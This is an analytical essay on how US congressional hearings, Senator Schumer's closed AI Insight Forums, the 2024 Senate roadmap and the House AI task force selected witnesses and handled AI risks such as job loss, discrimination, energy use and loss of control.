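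Ban and colleagues think committees want different information at each stage. Before a chair has taken a position, members are free to learn from people who know the subject. Once they have a bill to promote, they need to know which groups would support or oppose it. The numbers fit this account but don't prove it, since chairs may write bills on subjects they already understand. The large increase in witnesses from Congress may also just be sponsors testifying for their own bills.

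If the pattern holds for AI, Congress is most likely to hear about a diffuse spillover early on, while the researchers who study it are still invited to testify. After that, more of the invitations go to organizations with members, and the 300 million people who each lose $10 in the earlier example don't have one.

Party control also affects who testifies. When the House majority and the president belonged to different parties, the share of witnesses who were federal officials fell by 2.6 percentage points and the share who were researchers rose by 2.2. The drop in officials came mostly on issues that the president had stressed in State of the Union speeches. A majority has more reason to hear from the administration when the president belongs to the same party. In September 2025, under a Republican Congress and president, a Senate subcommittee opened its work with a hearing on the White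 House's AI plan, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *AI've Got a Plan* (2025).

### Congress's lost technology advisers

Committees could once also learn about new technologies from the Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress created in 1972 to study them and advise on scientific questions. Only committees, not individual members, could request its reports. Its staff also helped committees sort through competing expert opinions, which is useful when deciding whom to invite. An office like this could examine a risk that no company or lobby wanted to pay to publicize, although a committee chair could still decline to request a report on it.

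In 1995 the new Republican majority in the House eliminated the office's funding as part of a campaign to shrink government. It cut committee staff at the same time.

Ban and colleagues used the closure as a natural experiment. The House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space and Technology had requested dozens of reports from the office from 1990 to 1995, while the Small Business Committee had requested one. If the office had been helping committees find experts, the two heavy users should have lost more expert witnesses than other committees did.

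They did. Before 1995, the share of witnesses from universities and think tanks had moved in much the same way in both groups. Afterwards, it fell in the two heavy users relative to the others:

| Period | Change in share of researchers, relative to other committees |
|---|---|
| 1995–1996 | −4.6 points |
| 1997–1998 | −1.7 points |
| 1999–2000 | −3.7 points |

The average share before the reform was 7.3%, so even the smallest of these drops is about 24% of that average. The two committees also heard two fewer witnesses per hearing in 1995–1996, relative to the others, but that difference faded.

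This is decent evidence that losing in-house experts makes it harder for committees to find outside ones, not that outside experts replace those who leave. But only two committees were in the affected group, so the estimates are less certain than their statistical tests suggest. The comparison also controls only for changes that affected all committees equally. The staff cuts may have hurt these two more because scientific witnesses take more work to find, or their new Republican chairs may have wanted fewer academics.

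The same two committees have since held AI hearings, and researchers have been well represented at them. *House Hearing on AI* (Hendrix, 2023) lists five witnesses at a Science Committee hearing in June 2023, including three from research organizations, namely the RAND Corporation, Harvard and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. *US House Subcommittee Hosts Hearing* (Hendrix, 2025) reports that an Energy and Commerce subcommittee heard in May 2025 from the US Chamber of Commerce, an investment firm and two think tanks. The think tanks were the AI Now Institute, a critic of the large technology companies, and the R Street Institute, which promotes free markets. Ban and colleagues would put both think tanks in the same category of witness, so the share of researchers is a poor guide to which risks a committee hears about.

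In their 2024 book *Hearings on the Hill*, Ban and colleagues argue that close competition for control of government leads legislators to gather information selectively, which gives party leaders and interest groups a chance to control what Congress hears. *How Congress Gathers Information* (Ban, Park and You, 2025), a summary of the book, describes members as torn between responding to political pressure and writing laws that solve real problems.

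In *Scientists in Congress* (2026), Ban, Park and You used hearing transcripts from 1997 to 2018 to measure how much members engaged with a witness's analysis and how much they grandstanded, or used their time to send a political message. Members of both parties grandstanded more with researchers than with other witnesses, especially with researchers from think tanks and on polarized issues. Republicans grandstanded more than Democrats and engaged less with the analysis, most of all with university scholars. Members therefore probably grandstand less with an AI researcher when the parties haven't yet taken sides on her subject, though the transcripts predate the current debate on AI.

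### Six Senate hearings on AI

Between 2023 and 2024, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee under Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, held six hearings in a series called "Oversight of AI". Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analyzed all 15 hours of testimony. She classified the witnesses by affiliation, then marked passages of one to six lines and grouped them into themes. Three ideas kept recurring:

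- **AI will bring enormous benefits.** Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company hoped to build tools that could one day help cure cancer, and added that its current systems couldn't. Senators tended to repeat the hope and drop the qualification.
- **AI is inevitable.** William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia said the genie was already out of the bottle. Blumenthal doubted that a pause in development would ever happen.
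- **AI is a national contest.** Witnesses and senators contrasted a light American approach with China's, and spoke of AI as a carrier of national values.

In Leach's view, these ideas came mainly from industry. They make strict regulation look futile or un-American, and they draw attention away from harms that are already happening, such as discrimination and the environmental cost of data centers.

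Part of her case rests on who testified. Leach writes that industry representatives made up ten of sixteen participants, but her own appendix lists 21:

| Classification in Leach's appendix | Number | Witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Technology industry only | 8 | Altman, Amodei, Montgomery, Dally, Smith, Ahmed, Colman, Gupta |
| Technology industry plus academia or ethics research | 3 | Marcus, Bengio, Mitchell |
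| Formerly in the technology industry | 2 | Toner, Saunders |
| Academia only | 3 | Russell, Hartzog, Jarvis |
| Media companies and trade associations | 3 | Coffey, LeGeyt, Lynch |
| State official | 1 | Scanlan |
| Academia, formerly civil society | 1 | Harris |

Eight of the 21 witnesses (38%) came from the technology industry. The share rises to 52% with the three who had ties both inside and outside the industry, and to 62% with the two former insiders, about the same as ten of sixteen. But the former insiders include William Saunders, who had left OpenAI, and the subcommittee called them to a hearing titled "Insiders' Perspectives", so counting them as industry voices is a stretch. The technology industry was the largest group among the witnesses, but Leach's word "overwhelmingly" is too strong.

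The absence of federal officials is more striking. If a quarter of witnesses are normally federal officials, the chance of drawing none in 21 random picks is about one in 400. No union testified either, but unions usually make up only 2% of witnesses, so that would happen by chance about six times in ten. Chairs don't pick witnesses at random, but the calculation shows that the absence of officials, unlike that of unions, needs an explanation.

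The July 2023 hearing, "Principles for Regulation", is the hardest case for Leach's reading. The witnesses were Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, and two prominent computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Bengio and Russell had both signed an open letter that year asking AI labs to pause the training of the most powerful systems for at least six months. Leach quotes Russell's estimate that AI could be worth $14 quadrillion as a sign of how widely people shared the industry's optimism. But Russell began with "If we succeed", and he had publicly called for a pause. At the same hearing, Blumenthal mentioned productive uses of AI and said "we haven't really talked about them much", which suggests that talk of benefits had not taken over the hearing.

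Leach's argument is better supported on the remedy. Blumenthal thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, and he had invited two people who wanted a pause. He said of the idea, "I don't think it's going to happen", which predicts the outcome without judging whether a pause would be wise. So a catastrophic risk could get most of a panel while its most drastic remedy got a sentence. But his reason was that companies were in a gold rush with few law enforcers around, which is also an argument for more enforcement.

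Leach's method also has a problem. She looked for ideas that rested on existing visions of progress or on the industry's account of the public interest, but she didn't count how often witnesses raised dangers. She can therefore show that these ideas were present, but not that they crowded the dangers out. It also isn't always clear who influenced whom. Senator Cory Booker used the genie metaphor at the first hearing, before Dally used it at the third.

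Her complaint is more justified for diffuse spillovers than for catastrophes. Judging by their titles, none of the six hearings was about discrimination, energy use or jobs. The journalism hearing concerned an industry with money and trade associations, and three of its four witnesses represented media companies. The hearing on election deepfakes seems to be an exception, since lost trust is a diffuse spillover, but three of its four witnesses ran AI companies. Firms that sell a remedy for a diffuse harm can sometimes draw attention to it. One of the three companies, Reality Defender, sells software for detecting deepfakes, so its chief executive had a commercial reason to stress the danger.

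### Two hearings with the subject in the title

Later chairs announced narrower subjects. Republicans in Congress tried and failed to halt state AI laws in the summer of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *‘Californication’ of AI Renews Republican Push for Federal Rules* (2025). That September, Darrell Issa, a California Republican, chaired a House Judiciary subcommittee hearing titled "AI at a Crossroads: A Nationwide Strategy or Californication?" He opened by warning that a patchwork of state laws would cost the country its lead over China, according to the official record, the House Judiciary Committee's *AI at a Crossroads* (2025).

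Three of the four witnesses largely shared his view. David Bray of the Stimson Center recommended a light touch. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute wanted the federal government, not the states, to set the rules for the most advanced models. The fourth, law professor Neil Richards, said taking this power from the states would be reckless.

Frazier did raise a catastrophic risk, testifying that AI had made it easier for bad actors to create biological weapons and that defenses hadn't kept pace. But he used this to argue for keeping states away from the training of advanced models, because a country with "second rate AI" would struggle to defend itself. Someone could use the same facts to argue for mandatory federal tests, but the hearing was about which level of government should regulate, so witnesses had little reason to explain what the regulation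 should contain.

Other harms also came up as arguments for or against state power. Richards cited children who become emotionally dependent on chatbots, court filings with invented citations and new ways of hacking to argue that states needed room to respond. Hank Johnson, the senior Democrat, recalled a Senate hearing two days earlier where parents had testified about children who died or went to hospital after using chatbots. Some of those parents attended this hearing as spectators, and Johnson used their case to argue that overriding state law could also take away a family's right to sue. A civil rights coalition and California's privacy regulator had no witness either, so Democratic members put their letters in the record. Issa presented an Apple data center in Nevada as an engineering success because it cools its equipment with local water and no conventional air conditioning. Water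 use by data centers is a spillover that worries some communities.

Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, chaired the other hearing, a Senate Commerce subcommittee session on March 3, 2026, titled "Less Hype, More Help: AI That Improves Safety, Productivity, and Care". Its purpose was to highlight "real-world AI success stories", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Budd Announces Subcommittee Hearing on March 3rd* (2026). Budd used "safety" mostly to mean that AI would make workplaces safer, whereas researchers on AI risk use the word to mean keeping AI systems from doing harm. Ted Cruz, who chairs the full committee, did say in the announcement that AI carried risks for workers and for children online.

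Three of the four witnesses came from companies, which made radiology software, industrial software and robots. Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat* (2026) reports that one of them, Damion Shelton, a co-founder of the humanoid robot maker Agility Robotics, warned that humanoid robots from his Chinese competitors had security vulnerabilities and sent data to remote servers.

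The fourth witness was Mark Muro of the Brookings Institution, a think tank. In his written statement, *Less Hype, More Help*, Muro (2026) noted worries about how data centers affect nearby communities. He also cited an estimate that 30% of workers could see generative AI disrupt at least half of their job's tasks. He suggested wage insurance and temporary income support for people who retrain, but mainly as ways to sustain the growth of AI. Helping displaced workers would "smooth adoption", he wrote, and give people more confidence in the technology. This may have been a good tactic, because it got job loss into a hearing on success stories, though more as an obstacle to adoption than as a harm in its own right.

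Both parties seem to have had a part in choosing the narrow subject. Budd's opening remarks, which the Senate Commerce Committee published, thank the committee's two senior Democrats for helping to put the hearing together. Democrats had their own reasons to like a session on better health care and safer factories, and benefits are an easy subject for both parties to agree on.

Risks left out of these two hearings could still be discussed in others, because committees divide up subjects by jurisdiction. Several AI risks have had their own hearings, the second of the five stages of attention. In June 2026, a House Homeland Security subcommittee held a hearing on what the most advanced models mean for cybersecurity, with witnesses from Google and from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers. Hendrix (2026) published the transcript in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity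 and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*. The Senate's health, education and labor committee held a hearing on AI's effects on families and the workforce (Senate HELP Committee, *Chair Cassidy Delivers Remarks During Hearing on AI’s Impact on American Families*).

In both cases, the committee already dealt with the underlying subject, whether computer networks or jobs. Loss of control is harder to assign to a committee. A cybersecurity panel can examine AI that hacks, and a health committee can examine AI that helps make a virus, but no committee's ordinary work covers an AI system that its own operators can't correct. A hearing on loss of control therefore depends more on finding a chair who is already interested, as Blumenthal was in July 2023.

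## Which risks came through the Senate's AI Insight Forums?

Between September 13 and December 6, 2023, four senators held nine closed AI Insight Forums, one of them on catastrophic risk. Holding their own meetings let them discuss AI risks without waiting for an interested committee chair. The four were Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, who controlled the Senate's schedule; Martin Heinrich, also a Democrat; and two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. On May 15, 2024, they published a policy roadmap that drew on the discussions. The roadmap and most of the participants' written statements are public, so readers can compare what participants asked for with what the four senators were willing to sign.

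### Why Schumer closed the doors

When Schumer announced the forums, he argued that the "traditional approach of committee hearings" wasn't enough for AI. He hoped to "supercharge" the committees' work and build consensus, according to Miller's (2023) *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*, a running record for the news site Tech Policy Press. The four hosts, who called themselves the Senate AI Working Group, gave two more reasons in the roadmap: no single committee's jurisdiction covers AI, and experts in different fields seldom get to challenge one another.

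Holding the forums behind closed doors also kept out cameras. Mike Capps, who runs the software company Howso and spoke at the seventh forum, thought this helped. He told Lazzaro (2023), in *2023’s most pleasant surprise*, that nobody was trying to create a partisan television moment and that the senators who came were there to learn.

The four hosts, two from each party, moderated the forums and invited every other senator. More than 65 senators came to the first forum, though they couldn't ask questions. About 20 senators and 60 staff members attended some part of the second, VentureBeat reported. Attendance then fell, mostly among Republicans. Miller names 15 senators besides the hosts at the last five forums, and only one of them, Bill Cassidy of Louisiana, was a Republican.

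The fourth forum had 16 participants and lasted two hours, which would have left each of them seven and a half minutes if no senator spoke. Dominique Harrison, a racial equity consultant who wanted to say more about discrimination in lending, told Miller that she never got the chance to raise her hand again.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, who attended the first forum, called closed sessions for tech giants a "terrible precedent" for writing laws. The sessions were only partly secret, since Schumer's website has written statements by most participants from the second forum on, and many participants talked to reporters. Several people told Miller that Hoan Ton-That, the head of the facial recognition company Clearview AI, got a notable amount of speaking time at the fourth forum, but outsiders cannot check this because there is no transcript. They also cannot tell whether a proposal that appears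 in a written statement but not in the roadmap was suppressed or never came up.

The forums produced agreement on general questions, which is easier to reach when nobody has to write specific legal duties. At the first forum, Schumer asked whether the government should play a role in regulating AI, and everyone raised a hand, including the heads of the largest AI companies. But they disagreed about whether Congress should create a new agency or rely on existing ones. Young said in November that he had expected more disagreement about the government's role and about protecting workers.

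### Ten subjects and nine meetings

Schumer first announced ten subjects. The hosts merged some, split one, and added another that wasn't on the list:

| Subject first announced | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Asking the right questions | Probably the opening forum |
| AI innovation | Second forum |
| Workforce | Third forum |
| Use cases and risk management | Fourth forum, on "high impact" uses such as lending and health care |
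| Privacy and liability | Sixth forum |
| Copyright and intellectual property | Part of the seventh forum |
| Transparency, explainability and alignment | Seventh forum, except alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend), which moved to the eighth |
| Guarding against doomsday scenarios | Eighth forum |
| National security | Ninth forum |
| AI's role in our social world | No forum of its own |

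The fifth forum covered the added subject, elections and democracy. The dropped subject would have been the natural place to discuss chatbots that act as friends or companions. Schumer did warn about emotional manipulation when he opened the sixth forum, and the official summary records agreement that AI, privacy and "our social world" deserve more study. Two years later, parents testified to a Senate committee about companion chatbots.

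Other subjects never had their own forum. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist and former White House adviser, told VentureBeat after the second forum that the lack of one on civil rights "continues to be a problem". The hosts didn't add one, although discrimination took up part of the fourth forum and much of the fifth. Environmental harm was one of ten topics at the fourth. There was also no forum on the dominance of a few large companies or on the use of AI to police immigrants.

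### Who was in the room

According to Miller's tracker, the first seven forums had 127 participants, 13 of them from labor unions. Both figures match the lists of names. The last two forums bring the total to 165. The Senate's list has 174 names because it shows a second representative at the first forum for nine organizations, including Meta and Palantir.

These are counts of attendances, so anyone who attended more than one forum is counted more than once. Miller writes that only two speakers did so, but the Senate's list shows five, including Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alex Karp, the head of Palantir.

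Sorting the 165 places by each person's stated affiliation gives this division:

| Affiliation | Places | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and investors | 63 | 38% |
| Think tanks, advocacy groups and other nonprofits | 47 | 28% |
| Universities | 22 | 13% |
| Unions, including the AFL-CIO Technology Institute | 16 | 10% |
| Trade and professional associations | 10 | 6% |
| Others, such as state officials and former federal officials | 7 | 4% |

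Some of these choices are debatable. Schmidt counts as a nonprofit representative here because he chairs a think tank, and reclassifying him and a few similar people would raise the companies' share by two or three percentage points. Even so, industry's share of the forums was about the same as at Blumenthal's six public hearings, where 38% of witnesses came from technology companies. Unions were much better represented at the forums and had no witness at the hearings. Neither series included a serving federal official.

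The mix of participants varied a good deal between forums, which the averages don't show. Five of the 15 people at the workforce forum led or represented unions, and only four came from companies. Miller counts 21 participants at the national security forum, including two from civil society groups and one from a union. That count is right if "civil society" means the American Civil Liberties Union and the Brennan Center for Justice. Three more participants came from think tanks concerned with defense and competition with China, and ten came from companies and investors.

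The guest list affected what people discussed. Schumer mentioned China or the Chinese eight times in opening remarks of about 450 words, then asked Schmidt the first few questions. Participants said little about the dangers of spending more on military AI, or about whether to do it at all. Matthew Biggs, the president of a union of federal engineers and other professionals, did object when companies asked the government to "make big bets on AI", reminding them that this meant billions of taxpayers' dollars.

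The forums also differed in influence. About 60% of participants in the first were prominent figures from technology companies, and two-thirds of the Senate attended. Many senators therefore saw only the least balanced of the early meetings.

### The doomsday forum

On the morning of December 6, 17 participants met for the eighth forum, in a room more crowded than usual with guests and staff. Two Democratic senators, Tammy Baldwin and Alex Padilla, joined the hosts for at least part of it. The plan was to spend an hour on risks and an hour on remedies.

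Schumer began by giving each participant 30 seconds or less to state a "p(doom)", meaning the probability that artificial general intelligence turns out disastrously for humanity, and a "p(hope)". One participant called this "kind of surreal" in Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year*. The answers varied widely, and some people declined to give one. Schumer wouldn't tell Axios his own.

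Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about loss of control, put the chance of doom in the double digits. He told Miller that the exact number hardly mattered, because the odds of a coin flip and of Russian roulette are both unacceptable. Stuart Russell rejected the question, arguing that the chance of doom, unlike the chance of rain, depends on decisions people are still making.

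Hodan Omaar, an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, was skeptical of the long-term risk and compared it to other hypothetical and unproven dangers, such as physicists creating a black hole with a particle accelerator. Okezue Bell, the president of the advocacy group Fidutam, was less dismissive but wanted to start with discrimination and disinformation. He thought these could "snowball" into much larger dangers, so dealing with them now would also reduce the long-term risk.

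Russell was struck that several people had put their p(doom) at zero, which he told Miller "coincided almost perfectly" with having a financial interest in AI. He was a little surprised that the senators had invited such people to a discussion of extreme risk.

The pattern is plausible, since seven of the 17 came from companies or investment firms. But nobody published the answers, and the correlation wouldn't show whether financial interest shaped people's views, because people who think AI is safe are more likely to invest in it. A nonprofit that exists to study a danger also has some interest in the danger being real. Attendees also discussed whether AI companies exaggerate the risk to win regulations that keep out competitors. Some told Miller that the others quickly rejected this theory. Financial interest could lead an executive to play down or exaggerate the risk, depending on whether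 the likely rules would hurt her company or its rivals, so it is weak evidence of how large the risk is.

His other complaint is harder to answer. He said people are entitled to doubt the risk if they already know how to keep such a system under control, but nobody in the room claimed to know. Some participants wanted more time for remedies. The campaigners faced the difficulty Kingdon described, because they had a problem but no finished proposal to attach to it.

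The hosts' official summary says that participants "varied substantially" in their concern and mostly agreed on the need for more research and collaboration. Schumer told reporters that some people were less alarmed than he had expected. When experts only give quick numbers, a senator can hear that they disagree without learning why, and their disagreement is a convenient reason to ask for another study.

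### From the forums to the roadmap

The senators couldn't impose requirements through their roadmap, but they could ask Senate committees to write them. They were fairly definite on some subjects. For example, they supported "a strong comprehensive federal data privacy law" and listed what it should cover. Their wording on four other risks can be compared with their wording on privacy.

**Loss of control.** The senators acknowledge "the threat of potential doomsday scenarios" in the introduction, but none of their recommendations mentions an AI system that its operators can't correct or stop. The closest is the call for an analysis of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which appears in the national security section rather than in "Safeguarding Against AI Risks".

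In that section, the senators ask committees to develop a framework specifying "what circumstances would warrant a requirement of pre-deployment evaluation". Before testing could be required, a committee would have to write the framework, decide that the circumstances had arisen, and pass a bill. In the meantime, the senators encourage companies to test their systems and not to release any that fall short of industry standards. They also ask for money for the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, without naming an amount.

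The senators went further on catastrophes involving a foreign enemy. They supported defense funding to assess and reduce chemical, biological and nuclear threats that AI makes worse. They also asked committees for a way to decide when an AI system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it, as it does with nuclear secrets. Such measures are easier to recommend because agencies already work on these threats and the remedy is mostly public spending, whereas a rule against losing control of AI would fall on American developers.

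**Job loss.** Bonnie Castillo, the executive director of National Nurses United, wanted employers to prove that their AI tools were safe and fair, and nurses to have a legal right to bargain over them. Claude Cummings, the president of the Communications Workers of America, wanted a ban on abusive surveillance at work and a human to hear appeals against AI decisions. The senators encouraged efforts to ensure that unions and others "are consulted". They recommended legislation on training and retraining, and for displacement they asked for "exploration of the implications and possible solutions". They also praised a bill under which the Bureau of Labor Statistics would measure what automation does to jobs. Job loss therefore reached the fourth stage of attention, a bill, but only for collecting data.

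**Discrimination.** Damon Hewitt, who leads the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, wanted rules requiring companies to test AI tools before and after release, much like environmental impact assessments. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, worried that some tools, such as software that judges job candidates from video, don't work for anyone. His written statement urged policymakers to "consider minimum performance requirements" for consequential decisions, so senators weren't the only ones using tentative wording.

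In the roadmap, the senators acknowledge that "some have concerns" about unequal effects, including "unintended harmful bias", and encourage committees to "explore" how AI affects parts of the population differently, "both positively and negatively". They are firmer elsewhere, asking committees to find and fill gaps in existing law, if necessary with case-by-case requirements for high-risk uses. They also ask for legislation that ensures financial firms use "accurate and representative data".

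**Energy use.** The senators encouraged the Energy Information Administration, the federal energy statistics agency, to include data centers in its voluntary surveys. They also asked committees to keep addressing AI's rising demand for energy and to "mitigate where possible", so that the country could "remain competitive with the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] and keep energy costs down". They did not mention carbon emissions or water. Energy use got into the roadmap as a problem of competition and cost rather than an environmental one, and Baumgartner and Jones would expect a neglected issue to be taken up through this kind of reframing.

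| Risk | Session of its own? | Main request to committees | Nearest of the three verbs | Furthest stage in the roadmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Yes, the eighth forum | Define AGI and assess its likelihood and risks | Study | Recommendation |
| Job loss | Yes, the third forum | Write training legislation; explore displacement | Consider, for training; study, for displacement | Bill, to collect data |
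| Discrimination | No, but part of two forums | Explore unequal effects; fill gaps in existing law | Study, with firmer wording on finance | Recommendation |
| Energy use | No | Survey it; mitigate "where possible" | Study | Recommendation |

None of the four got a plain "require". Kingdon's account explains the treatment of loss of control well, because that risk had no finished remedy, but it doesn't explain the treatment of discrimination. The White House had published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in 2022, civil rights groups had model legislation, and participants had described specific tests. Wilson's focus on who pays explains this case better. An obligation to test hiring software would fall on identifiable companies, while a survey or a training program would cost them little.

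The language about money supports this reading. The senators wanted non-defense spending on AI innovation to reach "at least $32 billion per year", and to do so "as soon as possible". Everyone at the second forum had agreed on spending at least that much.

### The critics and the hosts' answer

Reactions from civil society were mostly hostile. *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) collected 20 statements. Janet Haven, who runs the research institute Data & Society and had spoken at the eighth forum, called the roadmap a "warmed-over white paper" of things for Congress to "consider" or "explore". Spencer Overton, a law professor at George Washington University, counted three uses of the word "bias", two of them in the appendix, which is correct if "biased" is included. Hewitt compared the result to a treadmill. His statement that it was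 "completely devoid" of substantive recommendations on civil rights is overstated, since the roadmap has passages on finance and on gaps in the law, but these fall far short of what he had asked for.

Alondra Nelson, who led the work on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and attended the second forum, made the criticism most relevant to consensus-building. She wrote that the roadmap "starts where many attempts at landmark legislation end", already whittled down by compromise. Normally a sponsor introduces an ambitious bill and gives up parts of it to win votes. If the compromise comes first, the committees start with the weakened version and have to bargain again.

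Five days after the roadmap came out, a coalition published an alternative "shadow report", Friends of the Earth's *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat* (2024). Thirteen groups wrote it, including the privacy organization EPIC (2024), which counted 53 organizations and advocates behind the report's release. The thirteen groups argued that putting industry in charge of the process had led to an outcome that industry liked. They organized 206 sources into eleven subjects that they said needed enforceable laws, including racial justice, labor, competition, poverty and climate change.

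The coalition also claimed that 41% of forum participants had ties to the technology industry. Miller's count after six forums was also 41% (44 of 108), but it covered industry in general, including banks and other businesses.

The shadow report shows what the roadmap lacked. The senators left market concentration, the policing of immigrants and the effects on poor and disabled people almost or entirely out of their recommendations, and gave no reason. The coalition's claim that the environment was left out of the conversation is a little too strong, since participants in the fourth forum discussed it. The coalition's members also reached a consensus on priorities, but their eleven subjects don't include loss of control, which several forum participants considered the most important risk.

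Other critics thought the senators had worried too much about catastrophe. Matt Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank at George Mason University, objected to provisions "tuned to grapple with overhyped, unempirical apocalyptic risks", especially the idea of treating some AI systems like nuclear secrets. Fortune (2024) reported that the senators had "punted on AI regulation". Support for the roadmap came mainly from industry and groups that wanted light regulation. The head of IBM promised to help carry it out, and Omaar welcomed its emphasis on innovation.

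The hosts had said before they wrote the roadmap that they wanted the committees to write the laws. Rounds told reporters after the last forums that the group had "five or six" bills in mind, but he declined to name them because committees would be less willing to take up legislation if the hosts claimed "pride of ownership". Schumer said AI was too broad for Congress to legislate in every area. In the roadmap, the hosts described their proposals as areas of consensus and "not an exhaustive menu".

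Deferring to committees made procedural sense, because four senators who published finished bills would have annoyed the chairs whose support they needed. But deference doesn't explain why the roadmap is so uneven. The senators named six bills, four of them in the section on innovation and none in the section on risks. They also put a dollar figure on research, even though the appropriations committee guards its authority over spending. They could have been specific on matters under other committees too.

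Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who lead the AI Now Institute, called the forums a "stalling tactic". That is hard to establish, because nobody knows what the Senate would have passed without the forums. Schumer had said in November 2023 that legislation was months away, "not days, not years". According to Friends of the Earth, he had not brought any AI bill to the floor by the time the roadmap appeared. This is consistent with deliberate delay, but also with the difficulty of finding 60 Senate votes for any regulation.

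### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Some critics of the doomsday forum objected to its subject, arguing that time spent on hypothetical disasters takes attention away from people whom AI is harming now. A *Nature* editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* discusses at length, was headed "Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Early news coverage of the first forum gave these critics some support. It emphasized Elon Musk's warning of "civilizational risks", as Ryan-Mosely noted in *MIT Technology Review*, though researchers on bias also attended.

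Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, broke this "distraction argument" into parts. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, and leads companies to frame the debate around the future and politicians to focus their proposals on future AI. The second is that these effects draw attention away from present harms. For each effect, they asked whether it was real, whether talk of existential risk had caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

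Swoboda and colleagues found the argument largely unsupported because most of its links were weak. Investment did soar, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the worry. Executives do dominate many policy debates, but tobacco and energy executives did too, and they usually played risks down. Politicians, meanwhile, were acting on current harms. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job displacement. Swoboda and colleagues did accept that there could be some trade-offs. Someone mainly worried about bias might prioritize cleaning up training data, for instance, which might do little against loss of control.

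An employee of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, co-wrote the paper, so it isn't a neutral assessment. Its analysis also relies heavily on a governor and a president, who can each act on many subjects at once, while Congress can attend to fewer.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) provides the best experimental evidence. It reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants were randomly assigned to see either no headlines or five headlines with opening text about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would differ in content but not tone. Participants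 then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were and how large their impact would be.

Reading about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. It didn't consistently make them less concerned about immediate harms:

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier study | Third study |
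|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 (first study) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (second study) | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 (second study) | +0.11 |

Only the drop of 0.42 points looks like distraction. It fell just short of statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests (adjusted p = 0.051), and it disappeared in the third study. Only the first increase, in capability, remained significant after the correction. Participants in the third study also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, and thought AI was more capable of causing them, whichever headlines they had read.

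This is good evidence about how people react to a few headlines, but weaker evidence about the effects of months of news coverage. Participants could also rate every risk highly without giving anything up, whereas a senator with nine meetings to fill has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, makes a similar distinction. It treats the result as evidence against simple distraction in individuals, but says it is still an open question what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

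The forums are a small piece of evidence that catastrophic risk did not crowd out present harms. In their roadmap, the senators recommended legislation on retraining and on data in finance, but only requested analysis of loss of control. It is also unclear whether the eighth forum took the place of one on civil rights, since the hosts gave whole sessions to innovation and national security too, and made their most generous recommendations on those subjects. Topics did compete for a place in the schedule, but catastrophic risk was only one of them.

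## Which AI risks did other working groups and task forces keep?

In February 2024, while the four senators were still working on their roadmap, House party leaders set up a bipartisan group. Many state governments already had committees on AI, and that autumn California's governor asked three academics for advice on the most advanced models. These groups had different members and different instructions. If they all dropped the same risks as the senators, the cause is probably something such groups have in common; otherwise, the differences between them may help explain why some risks were dropped.

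### The House task force

Speaker Mike Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, each appointed twelve members to the House task force on AI (Office of Hakeem Jeffries, *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report*, 2024). Jay Obernolte, who later worked on the FRONTIER Act, chaired it, with the Democrat Ted Lieu as co-chair. The members ranged from Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez on the left to Eric Burlison of the hard-right Freedom Caucus. Seven of the 24 were from California.

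House leaders picked the task force's members from the committees that deal with AI, and the task force consulted those committees on its report. The four senators had handed their recommendations to committee chairs who hadn't written them. This was less of a problem for the House task force because some of its members had influence in the committees that would receive its report. One of them, French Hill, became chair of the Financial Services Committee a month after the report came out.

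The leaders asked the task force to explore how Congress could keep the United States ahead in AI, while considering guardrails against "current and emerging threats". This didn't rule out catastrophic risks. The members spoke with more than 100 experts, officials and business leaders, according to The Hill, and published their conclusions on December 17, 2024. The 253-page report has 66 findings and 89 recommendations, according to *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024). So members of both parties will endorse a very long list of priorities, as long as no item requires them to give up much.

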